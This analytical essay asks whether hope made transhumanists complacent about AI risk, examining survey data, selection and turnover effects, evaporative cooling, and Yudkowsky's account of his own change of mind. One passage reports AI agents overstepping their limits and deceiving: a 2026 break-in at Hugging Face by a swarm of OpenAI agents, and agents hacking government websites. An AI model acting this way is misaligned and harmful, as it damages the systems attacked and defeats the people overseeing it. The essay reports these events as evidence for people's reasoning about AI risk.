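Most outsiders know the two camps through a few public figures, and a strong opinion helps a person become one. A reporter writing about AI and extinction gets a better opening from someone who puts the risk at 99.5 percent than from someone who puts it anywhere between 2 and 30 percent. Donors also tend to support a definite cause. They can give to Yudkowsky's institute if they fear superhuman AI, or to Metzger's alliance if they think the fear is overblown, but someone who is unsure has no comparable cause to raise money for. Readers probably prefer certainty too, since a confident forecast is easier to remember and pass on.

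A movement can look more extreme than it is if people with strong views are more likely to become well known. Suppose a movement has 2,000 members, of whom 100 are nearly certain that AI will cause a catastrophe, 100 are nearly certain that it will not, and 1,800 are somewhere in between. If one in ten people at each end becomes well known, but only one in 200 of the rest, the public will hear of 29 members, 20 of them from the two ends. People with extreme views would then make up about 70 percent of the well-known members but only a tenth of the movement.

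AI researchers as a whole look much less divided than the famous advocates on each side. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Of these respondents, 64 percent gave some probability both to an extremely good long-run outcome and to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5 percent or more. Asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 5 percent of respondents chose "much slower", 16 percent chose "much faster", and about 80 percent chose something in between. Most respondents have no known connection with transhumanism, so the survey cannot measure the split within that movement, but it does make it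 doubtful that the subject itself forces people into two camps.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, sees the profession as more divided. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and describes two outlooks, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is that certain answers tend to go together. That would also happen if people were spread evenly between the two outlooks, so it does not establish that there are two separate groups. In the same survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. On a five-point scale of agreement with that statement, safety researchers averaged 4.7, and people in industry, the least concerned group, averaged 3.7.

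We can judge the split among transhumanists more fairly by looking at people chosen before anyone knew what they would become famous for. The 34 people Hanson invited to discuss the singularity in 1998 come close to such a sample, and few have publicly joined either camp. Hanson did not choose them at random, and some may hold strong views in private, but the split still looks much smaller among them than in the newspapers.

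Public attention also weakens the split as evidence about hope. If readers and reporters pay most attention to the two ends of any range of opinion, a movement with thousands of argumentative members will almost certainly seem to have split, whether or not hope blinds people. Suppose the probability of a visible split is 0.95 if hope blinds people and 0.93 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.02, and someone who began 50 percent confident that hope blinds people would move only to 50.5 percent.

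Surprising life stories also attract attention. A man who once wanted to hasten superhuman AI and now wants to stop it makes a better subject for a profile than someone who has always been cautious, so the cases that the counterexample argument relies on are among the easiest to find. Yudkowsky and More still have a real disagreement about what to expect from AI, and people with strong views may have a large influence on policy even if there are few of them. But counting the famous people in each camp is a poor way to learn how hope affected the less famous members.

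### Whether study persuades people or filters them

Risk advocates sometimes tell sceptics to study the arguments properly, and they can add that most people who have done so are worried. In "But have they engaged with the arguments?", reposted on LessWrong by Noosphere89 (2025), the economist Philip Trammell explained why this agreement may be weak evidence. In his model, how convincing an argument seems to someone is its true strength plus a random error that averages zero. People who find the first round of arguments weak stop there. The others raise their remaining objections, hear replies, and decide again whether to continue. After a few rounds, most of those still listening believe the claim, but the people who found the earlier arguments weak have already left.

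Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people start on a claim with five rounds of argument, all equally good. Half of them are easily persuaded by reasoning of this kind and have a 90 percent chance of accepting each round, while the other half have a 30 percent chance. (Trammell's version needs only random errors, but lasting differences between people make the effect stronger.)

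| Round | People who hear it | People who accept it | Rate of acceptance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| 2 | 600 | 450 | 75% |
| 3 | 450 | 378 | 84% |
| 4 | 378 | 332 | 88% |
| 5 | 332 | 296 | 89% |

Acceptance climbs from 60 to 89 percent even though the fifth round is no better than the first. If all 1,000 people had to hear all five rounds, only about 30 percent would accept them all. The sceptics also leave at different points, 400 after the first round and 36 after the last. Believers can therefore truthfully tell any sceptic that most people who heard the argument she rejects found it convincing. Trammell points out that this makes the believers' position feel extremely secure, whether or not the claim is true. His examples were the claims that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money and that Sikhism is true.

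In the LessWrong discussion, Charlie Steiner suggested a variation in which people sample all the arguments and give up when they are fed up with the whole subject, and he thought the result would be much the same. Noosphere89 also quoted a more cynical point from the writer 1a3orn, that a movement with bad early arguments will meet fewer objections to its later ones. This is because the bad arguments drive away the people most likely to object, much as an implausible scam email drives away everyone but the gullible.

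Both camps have passed through filters of this kind. People who find Verdon's physics of civilisation silly are unlikely to finish his essay, so those who know e/acc best will mostly be those who like it. The filter could also explain why early risk advocates came from a movement as hopeful as transhumanism. The case for alarm about AI begins with the claim that machines may soon far surpass people, which few outside that movement took seriously in the 1990s. Transhumanists were more willing to listen, partly because they wanted some version of the claim to be true, so they were among the few who stayed long enough to hear why such machines might be dangerous. Their hope could have brought them to the argument for alarm even if it also made each of them somewhat less receptive to it.

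Agreement among people who have studied a subject can also come from understanding it. Nearly every mathematician who works through a long proof accepts the theorem, and hardly anyone thinks this is because the doubters dropped out. A LessWrong commenter called Raemon made a similar case about AI risk. He had hesitated for years because the arguments were complicated and he could imagine clever people talking him into something false. He was swayed by reading the critics' replies, including Hanson's, because many did not seem to understand or address the main points.

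Raemon's experience deserves some weight, because outsiders can check whether a critic has misdescribed an argument. But Trammell's model predicts that the people who remain will think poorly of the critics' reasons even when the critics are right. Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought the filter was so strong that such exchanges could provide only a little. When reposting the essay, Noosphere89 added that if ability in a difficult field is very unevenly distributed, a small group that nobody else agrees with may be the only people who understand the matter, and outsiders will be unable to tell it from a small group that has fooled itself.

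Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. They may have come to see the danger by thinking about it, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. Field found that 15 percent of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the result also fits the second explanation, because most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and people who apply for such a programme are usually worried already and learn the vocabulary later.

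Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that avoided the subject of extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, with no clear difference between the texts. This is only weak evidence against the idea that learning changes minds, because the readings took less than five minutes and just 87 people got past that stage of the survey.

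The researchers interviewed for *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) were closer to the audience that Trammell imagined, one that hears all the arguments whether it likes them or not. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting the main arguments for concern and asking what they thought. Five or six months later, 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted replied, and 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The answers don't show whether they had become more or less worried, and the study had no comparison group.

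The researchers who found the arguments valid also tended to work at higher-ranked universities and to have more influential publications. This supports the idea that understanding leads to concern, if success in machine learning makes someone a better judge of arguments about its distant future. That connection is uncertain, and Gates examined many correlations without adjusting for the fact that some would look impressive by chance.

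The Harvard talk persuaded some newcomers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. But the newcomers had chosen to attend, and the audience's median estimate before the talk was already about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers who answered a very similar question for Grace and colleagues. In effect, most of the newcomers had already selected themselves for concern about the risk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may also have felt pressure to report higher numbers after hearing the speaker.

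A better test would randomly assign half of a random sample of the public to a paid course covering the best arguments on both sides. Researchers would then compare everyone assigned to the course, including those who quit, with everyone who was not. If study only filters people, the two groups will have the same average p(doom), even if those who finish the course are more worried than those who quit. If study changes minds, the averages will differ.

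A difference could mean that people had understood something or merely that they had given in to skilful persuasion. To find out which, the researchers could ask each participant to explain the strongest arguments on both sides and have judges mark the explanations without knowing the participant's own view. If studying the arguments filters out people who don't understand them, those who quit should be worst at explaining the step that put them off. If they explain it as well as the believers do, their quitting is little evidence that they misunderstood it, and the agreement of those who remain is weaker evidence that the believers are right.

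A panel, which asks the same people again over time, would be cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute has one for forecasts about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among experts who answered in both the first and the eighth round, the share who rated AI becoming the "technology of the century" as the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. Because the same people answered both times, new arrivals cannot explain the rise. To test Trammell's argument, a panel would have to recruit people on their first visit to a site like LessWrong and keep surveying them even if they never went back.

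## Departures, new arrivals and new evidence

A community's average view can change even if no member changes their mind. In a hypothetical forum of 1,000 members, 200 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent and 800 put it at 5 percent, so the mean is 14 percent. Over the next few years, 600 of the calmer members lose interest and leave, which raises the mean to 27.5 percent. Then 400 newcomers join, each with an estimate of 30 percent, and the mean rises to 28.75 percent. The mean has roughly doubled, and the median has gone from 5 percent to 30 percent.

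In this case nothing had frightened the members, and any theory about their hopes or fears would be explaining a change that none of them had gone through. Someone who knew only the two averages would probably still ask what had frightened them.

### Stayers, leavers and newcomers

The change in a group's mean is the sum of three parts:

- The change among stayers is their new mean minus their old one.
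- The effect of exits is the share of the original members who left, multiplied by the gap between the stayers' old mean and the leavers' mean.
- The effect of entries is the newcomers' share of the new group, multiplied by the gap between the newcomers' mean and the stayers' new mean.

For the imaginary forum the sum looks like this:

| Part | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---:|
| Change among stayers | 27.5 − 27.5 | 0 |
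| Exits | 0.6 × (27.5 − 5) | 13.5 |
| Entries | 0.5 × (30 − 27.5) | 1.25 |
| Total | 28.75 − 14 | 14.75 |

The parts can also have opposite signs. If the worried half of the 400 stayers had gone from 50 percent to 40 and the other half from 5 percent to 4, their mean would have fallen by 5.5 points. Exits would still add 13.5 points and newcomers 4, so the forum's mean would rise from 14 to 26 percent even though every continuing member had become less worried.

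Most surveys of online communities are repeated cross-sections, in which researchers question whoever is present each time. On the forum, this method would give 14 percent and then 28.75 percent, figures equally consistent with the story above and with one in which frightening news converted hundreds of people. Asking respondents when they joined helps a little, because the researcher could then exclude the newcomers and find that the earlier members now average 27.5 percent. But the researcher still could not tell whether those members had become more worried or calmer members had left.

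A panel would settle this by showing that the same 400 stayers had also averaged 27.5 percent in the first round. But panels lose people too, and comparing everyone in the first round with everyone still answering in the second would repeat the cross-section's mistake. In a good panel, researchers also keep questioning people who have left the forum, since some of them may become alarmed later.

In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2020) separated individual change from turnover on Reddit, a very large discussion site. They analysed 5.1 billion comments posted over 14 years and placed about 10,000 communities on a left-right scale according to which users commented in them, ignoring what the comments said. The scores agreed closely with the affiliations that political communities declared. Reddit became much more polarised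 around the 2016 American presidential election, but individual users rarely did. The shift came disproportionately from people who were new to Reddit or had not previously taken part in its political discussions.

This is a good precedent for doubting that changes in a community reflect changes in its individual members. But Waller and Anderson measured where people commented, so they would have missed anyone who grew more extreme without changing forums. Reddit is also far larger and easier to join than a transhumanist mailing list was in 1995, so the finding may not apply there.

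Turnover need not make a community more extreme, either. *Dynamics of collective minds in online communities* (2025) models how online communities associate ideas about vaccines with each other, and treats turnover as a temporary weakening of a community's memory of its own past. In the model, communities that started close to the general public's associations moved away from them, while those that started far away moved closer, and these shifts persisted after the turnover stopped. A group with unusual ideas could therefore become more ordinary as its founders leave, although this depends on assuming that turnover works like forgetting.

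Movement between groups can mislead even more. When someone who puts the risk at 30 percent leaves a mailing list that averages 14 percent for a forum that averages 60 percent, the average falls in both places. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. The people who stayed on the old transhumanist lists may look complacent partly because worried members moved to forums such as LessWrong.

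### Evaporative cooling

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Yudkowsky proposed a theory of how departures change a group. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by holding it in a trap that only the fastest atoms can escape. Each escaping atom takes more than the average energy with it, so the rest become colder. Yudkowsky thought a group might respond similarly to a shock such as a failed prophecy or a scandal. The more sceptical members, who had been restraining the fanatics, would leave first. The average member would then be more fanatical, and later discussions would be between extreme believers and slightly less extreme ones.

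In his theory, departures can make a group more extreme in two ways. The group shifts as soon as the doubters leave, before anyone has changed their mind. Those who remain then hear fewer objections and may become more convinced. In a panel study, this later hardening would appear as change among the people who stayed, even though the departures caused it, so a researcher could easily mistake it for the effect of a new argument or a stronger wish.

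One of Yudkowsky's examples is a transhumanist mailing list where a small group of "social democratic" transhumanists insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians left, most of the others stopped posting, and the list moved well to the left. He doubted that anyone had planned this, but he did not name the list or give figures. Hughes, on the other side of the same political divide, complained of abuse that drove away people who disliked the libertarians' style. Both accounts may be true of different lists or different years. If so, the politics of these communities, and with it their attitude to regulating AI, depended partly on which members could tolerate the arguments.

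The theory starts from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had infiltrated a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when the prediction failed, the believers kept their beliefs and sought converts more eagerly than before. It attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's actions. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy will look for reasons to keep believing it. Yudkowsky accepted that groups often come back stronger from such shocks, but offered the departure of members as another explanation, citing one who walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land.

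It now seems doubtful that Martin's group came back stronger after its prophecy failed. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses magazines of the period and Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that the group had been recruiting energetically for months before the predicted flood. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Her group broke up. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which neither defend the failed prophecy nor promote the message she first used to explain it away.

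The researchers had also influenced the group they were studying. Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned to announce that his doubts were gone. Her message that the group's goodness had averted the flood came only after this announcement. Another observer pretended to receive messages from space. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* adds that the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group, which would make any claim about its members' average conviction hard to interpret.

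Some of Kelly's conclusions go further than his evidence. He found no formal recantation by Charles and Lillian Laughead, Martin's most important followers, but infers from their failure to promote the prophecy that they gave it up. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the flood failed to arrive, and that flaws in one study damage the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. In the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, one participant pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay relied on the discredited book. Another objection raised there was that Kelly had shown that the authors interfered more than they admitted, not that they knew their main claims were false.

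Other failed prophecies offer little support for the theory. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group that had no surge in recruitment after their prophecies failed, and the Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whom Yudkowsky also used as an example, found that failed predictions hurt their recruiting. Dawson (1999) reviewed the literature and concluded that many groups do survive such failures, for more complicated reasons than Festinger gave. Kelly replies that surviving groups are much easier to study than ones that disappeared, and that a Canadian group on Dawson's list was already defunct according to the source Dawson had used. When whole groups drop out of the evidence, survival looks more common than it is.

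Part of Yudkowsky's theory survives because it doesn't depend on the flying saucer case. The 1956 book lists 33 people at the group's meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, of whom eight were heavily committed, seven had some doubts and 18 could hardly be called members. Several who left early in the crisis seem to have been loosely attached, including a new follower who went for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back. If everyone but the eight had left, the heavily committed would have risen from 24 percent of the group to 100 percent, though they could have been no more committed than before. A group of eight may also soon stop meeting.

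In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman made a related point about firms and organisations. He argued that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave when it declines, so the organisation loses the complaints that might have helped it improve. There is therefore good reason to think that departures can radicalise a group, but how much they have done so in a particular case has to be measured. If a tenth of the members leave and their estimates of a risk average 5 points below everyone else's, the group's mean estimate rises by half a point, which is too small a change for a survey of a few hundred people to detect.

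### How many people leave, and why

Effective altruism has better records of who stays than the transhumanist lists do, and it overlaps heavily with the community worried about AI. Even so, estimates of its annual retention have ranged from 85 percent to 99.6 percent. After five years, 56 percent of the original members would have left at the lower rate and 2 percent at the higher one. If the leavers' p(doom) averaged 10 points below the stayers', their departure would have raised the group's mean by 5.6 points in the first case, an important part of the community's history, and by a negligible 0.2 points in the second.

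The estimates vary so much partly because people disagree about what counts as leaving. *More empirical data on value drift* counts someone as having dropped out only if they have stopped both engaging with the community and working on anything the community commonly considers high-impact. A person who leaves every forum but keeps researching AI safety has therefore not dropped out. This definition is sensible for finding out whether people still do useful work, but it misses the departures that change a forum's average. The review concluded that highly engaged people drop out less often than earlier estimates suggested.

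Estimates of how many people stay in effective altruism also depend on the method used. *Empirical data on value drift* covers people its author knew from their first year in the movement, about five years earlier. It includes only those who had identified with the movement for at least six months and had done something for it, such as working for one of its organisations or pledging part of their income. This leaves out people who tried the movement for a month and disappeared, so retention looks higher. Matching email addresses across several years of the movement's survey makes retention look lower. It found only about 27 percent of respondents again, partly because people had changed address.

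Someone who doesn't answer a survey may also still be a member. *EA Survey 2018 Series* examines how long people stay in the movement. Commenters on it disagreed about which way non-response would bias the result, but agreed that it makes the true retention rate hard to estimate. The LessWrong census of rationalists has the same weakness, since the number of respondents has varied widely between rounds.

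Another approach is to ask current members whether they expect to stay. Sleegers and Moss (2023), in *EA Survey 2022*, found that 84.1 percent of respondents thought they were likely still to be involved in three years. People don't always predict this well, and the survey missed those who had already left. It also found that respondents who gave priority to longtermist causes, which include AI risk, were more satisfied with the community than those who gave priority to nearer-term causes such as global poverty. If dissatisfied people leave, the share of the movement worried about AI could rise even if nobody changes their mind.

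That is plausible, but satisfaction may have little to do with leaving. In 2024, respondents again rated their chances of staying, and by then their answers hardly varied with how much priority they gave AI risk. Sleegers and Moss also found that recent recruits were more satisfied than people who had joined earlier. A steady loss of unhappy members should have the opposite effect, because the veterans who remained would be the more contented ones. People may become disillusioned the longer they stay, or the early recruits may always have been harder to please. Telling these explanations apart would require a survey that follows the same people over time.

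The reasons people leave are harder to establish than the number who do. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* reports that most respondents found effective altruism neutral or good for their mental health, but warns that people who left after bad experiences are probably under-represented. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed amid fraud. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* found that trust in the movement's main organisations was later slightly lower than just after the collapse, and that 41 percent of respondents at least somewhat agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum. These respondents had stayed in the movement, so their complaints are only a rough guide to why others left.

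Organisers and participants who remained active in the movement, rather than the people who left, are the source for accounts of departures from the transhumanist lists. They mention abusive arguments or practical work elsewhere, neither of which is about AI. Departures over a list's tone change the average view of AI among those who remain only if people who dislike the tone also tend to differ about AI. They might well differ, since politics and temperament could affect both. But even many departures could leave the average almost unchanged if the reasons for leaving were unrelated to people's views on AI.

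### When everyone's evidence changes

Even a perfect panel would show how much its members changed, but not necessarily why. If the same people became more worried about AI between 2025 and 2026, their hopes might have faded, or they might have been reacting to the news. Researchers call a change that affects everyone alive at a particular time a period effect. Because the panel's members all lived through the same year, it is hard to tell which of that year's events changed them.

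In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Albeu's *OpenAI dhe Anthropic kërkojnë sërish kufizime për modelet e inteligjencës artificiale*, an Albanian news article, reports that agents from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had also shown deceptive behaviour, including hacking government websites in the United States and Australia. Until then, the claim that AI agents might attack real systems without permission had rested largely on argument and controlled tests. Now people could revise their views based on an actual case, whatever they wanted from the technology.

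Several leaders of AI companies then called for a slower pace. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing stricter testing, coordination between companies and international cooperation. According to Reuters' *Les leaders du secteur technologique et les gouvernements divisés face aux craintes*, he presented the Hugging Face attack as a decisive sign that AI could do catastrophic damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and that Amodei's plan included offices, badges and company laptops for them.

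Others saw the same events and disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected calls for a slowdown and said each laboratory should be responsible for the safety of its own models. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia saw no need for new regulation. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, director of a major Chinese laboratory, as saying that "development is paramount". He favoured restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted mandatory reporting of incidents but thought evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests.

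By the end of November, supporters of restraint had begun to differ about what to limit. Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI could become, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, summed up the difference as one between limiting how fast AI advances and limiting how far it surpasses human intelligence.

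It is tempting to read these reactions as a test of character, in which the people who changed course are admitting that hope had blinded them and the people who did not are still blind. Two invented executives show why this fails. Before 2026 both put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent. Anna's evidence supported that figure. Ben's evidence supported 20 percent, but he wanted AI to succeed so badly that he talked himself down to 5. Both then judge that an attack like the one on Hugging Face was four times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by four:

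(1 ÷ 19) × 4 = 4 ÷ 19, or a probability of about 17 percent

Anna and Ben both move from 5 percent to 17 percent, although only Ben had been complacent. Without wishful thinking, he would have moved from 20 percent to 50 percent. An observer can discover this only by knowing what evidence Ben had before the attack, which the attack does not reveal.

A view that barely changes is just as hard to interpret. Ben's hope might also lead him to play down the attack and treat it as only twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, which would put his estimate at less than 10 percent. But a person with no such hope could reach the same figure by reasoning that agents that break out of a cybersecurity test are a problem for security engineers and provide little evidence about human extinction. Zuckerberg and Huang may be thinking wishfully, but they also run companies that would lose money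 in a slowdown, and they may honestly believe that individual laboratories can handle the danger.

The leaders who endorsed restraint have interests too. Amodei's November essay was his first major piece after Anthropic's stock market listing, which raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A company near the front may gain from rules that slow its competitors, or may want to reassure regulators and investors. But Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which probably put it at some disadvantage. Amodei said the delay was due to the need for better security and alignment, and that no safety incident had caused it, so not every cautious step that year was a response to the attacks.

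Supporting a slowdown also did not require anyone to give up hope. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praised AI's contribution to science and medicine in the same post that asked for limits. Altman may have remained as hopeful as before while changing his estimate of the danger, or he may have kept the same estimate and changed his view of which policies had become practical, since a limit that rivals also accept puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than one it adopts alone.

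Altman's record is a reason to take this second possibility seriously. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and at the end of that year he helped found OpenAI. In 2023, well before any agent attacked Hugging Face, Musk backed a call for a six-month pause. Both men therefore thought AI might be dangerous before the events of 2026. Between 2015 and 2026, Altman may have acted complacently despite his concerns, or he may have believed that careful people should build the technology before careless ones did. His support for a slowdown in 2026 fits either explanation.

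New evidence can also alter a community by changing who belongs to it. On Reddit, the 2016 election drew in the people who made the site more polarised. A break-in by AI agents may bring frightened people to LessWrong for the first time and persuade some of its bored sceptics to take another look at the subject. A 2027 survey of the site could then find a much higher average p(doom) than in 2025, because the break-in had changed both members' minds and the membership itself.

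## Conversion stories told afterwards

Some people in this history changed their minds and later explained why, Yudkowsky at the greatest length. In 1996 he wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, and by 2008 he was warning that a carelessly built one would wipe out humanity. That September he began a series of autobiographical essays about the change on Overcoming Bias, the blog he then shared with Hanson. He is the main example in the counterexample argument, but parts of the essays seem to support the complacency argument.

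### Yudkowsky's account of his mistake

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces the mistake to his parents, who told him that experience mattered more than intelligence. He reacted by valuing intelligence above almost everything else. When he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, he knew at once that he would spend his life trying to start one. People objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being good. He thought this was obviously false because he had used his own intelligence to work out his moral code, and he concluded that a superintelligence would be supremely moral.

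By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he rebuilt from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Either life has a meaning or it does not. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, and building a superintelligence is no better or worse than anything else. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and D the advantage of building a superintelligence if it does. The expected advantage of building one is:

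p × D + (1 − p) × 0 = p × D

Yudkowsky argued that only the case in which life has a meaning affects the decision. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so people needed a superintelligence to find it for them, which made D positive. He told anyone who feared that the machine would kill everyone that, if it did, either killing everyone was the right thing to do or there was no right thing to do.

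The algebra is correct, but the argument assumes that any mind clever enough to discover what is right would necessarily do it. A machine might work out exactly what people ought to do and have no tendency to do it, in which case D could be enormously negative.

In 1997 or 1998, according to *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky was arguing with other enthusiasts about whether defending against molecular nanotechnology would be easy when he noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. He decided that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason for the plan he already had. In 2000 he began working on how to give an AI a morality. As he tells it in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, this was at first a backup in case life turned out to be meaningless. He admitted a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 percent, and repaired his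 plan after each small concession.

He credits the abstract idea of an optimisation process with ending all this in 2002. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes such a process as anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He had been contrasting natural selection, which is blind, with human intelligence, which looks ahead. A science fiction story he was trying to write gave him a third case, a physical effect that made a particular outcome happen without any thinking. All three steer the future, and something can do so without having anything like human wishes.

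He now pictured a superintelligence as a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, combined with a ranking of the outcomes. With a different ranking, the machine would steer towards something else with equal skill, so its skill does nothing to make it kind. He thought his 1997 design would have filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. This is presumably because a machine still looking for a purpose would collect things useful for any purpose.

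### Lost hope, an argument or an error

Yudkowsky attributes much of his mistake to hope. In *Raised in Technophilia* he describes the lens through which he read his favourite books about technology: "Hope. Optimism. Looking forward to a brighter future." He also recalls that when he noticed the danger of nanotechnology, he thought he must have been too attached to its benefits to see it earlier. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he compares himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt. He always wore a seat belt himself, but he had never really felt that the future could die.

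His account is direct testimony for the complacency argument. He says hope kept him from seeing the danger of nanotechnology until 1997 or 1998, and helped keep him from seeing the danger of AI for several more years. If he is right, hope delayed his alarm, even though he is an exception to the rule that hope prevents it.

Elsewhere in the series he gives other causes. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he writes that his ultimate flaw was demanding much less rigour from his own position than from the arguments against it, rather than technophilia. This may be compatible with hope as a cause, because people commonly lower their standards for conclusions they like, and hope could have been why he liked this one. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he explains why he carried on after noticing the problem of making AI safe. He thinks he "mostly" shrank from admitting that he wasn't ready to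 write code, partly because he feared how others would react and partly because he had absorbed the same attitude himself. "Above all", he writes, he had not grasped on a gut level that a mistake could kill him. Even a very self-aware writer apparently finds it hard to say how much each motive contributed.

In Yudkowsky's telling, an argument ended his mistake. He lost his faith in technology when he understood the danger, so that loss was part of the result and cannot have been the cause. His hope for a transformed future seems to have survived, but without the optimism. *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a page dated January of the year he gives for his realisation, discusses whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun. He later replaced it with a series of essays on the same subject. In a 2016 interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on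 the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist Horgan asked him what his utopia was, and he pointed to that series. He also said that outcomes are not good by default but that people can make them good through hard work.

### The account beside the early writings

Yudkowsky told this story from memory. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he writes that he cannot stand reading his old work, that people who were present had already corrected him once, and that he isn't sure what order the events happened in, "let alone what year". If he didn't look at his old posts before writing the essays, comparing the essays with the posts tests his memory.

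They agree on several points. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page that gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" This confirms that he was in a hurry. The word "interim" also fits the 1997 argument that people who don't know the meaning of life should build something that can find it.

In September 1998, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he would not wait for a slower route because he could not rely on the world "surviving that long". So he did fear for humanity's survival by about the time he later remembered, and he treated that fear as a reason to hurry. *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set a target date of 2010. Part of the plan survives in a long quotation by hollerith, a pseudonymous Hacker News user. The quoted passage calls 2010 the probable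 deadline for getting there before "other, more destructive technologies", and adds that 2005 would be better.

Yudkowsky wrote the mailing-list post *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2004) in December 2004, only two years after the date he gives for his realisation. In it, he says he used to believe that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent. He suspects he would have been less mistaken if his parents and others had not kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He also writes that being the best AI project counts for nothing if the project isn't good enough, a lesson he repeated in 2008 when he wrote that he "was not being graded on a curve". So he did not invent these parts of the story for his blog readers in 2008.

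Other parts fit less well. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky writes that his early self assumed any movement towards superintelligence was "a pure good without a hint of danger". But in the 1998 reply, another of his reasons for hurrying was that he trusted humans "even less than I trust AIs", which suggests he did not think AIs were harmless. In his 1997 argument, he also considered the possibility that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and accepted it. Accepting extinction because the machine would know best is a moral mistake, or perhaps a philosophical one. It does not necessarily involve complacency in belief, which means giving the danger too little probability.

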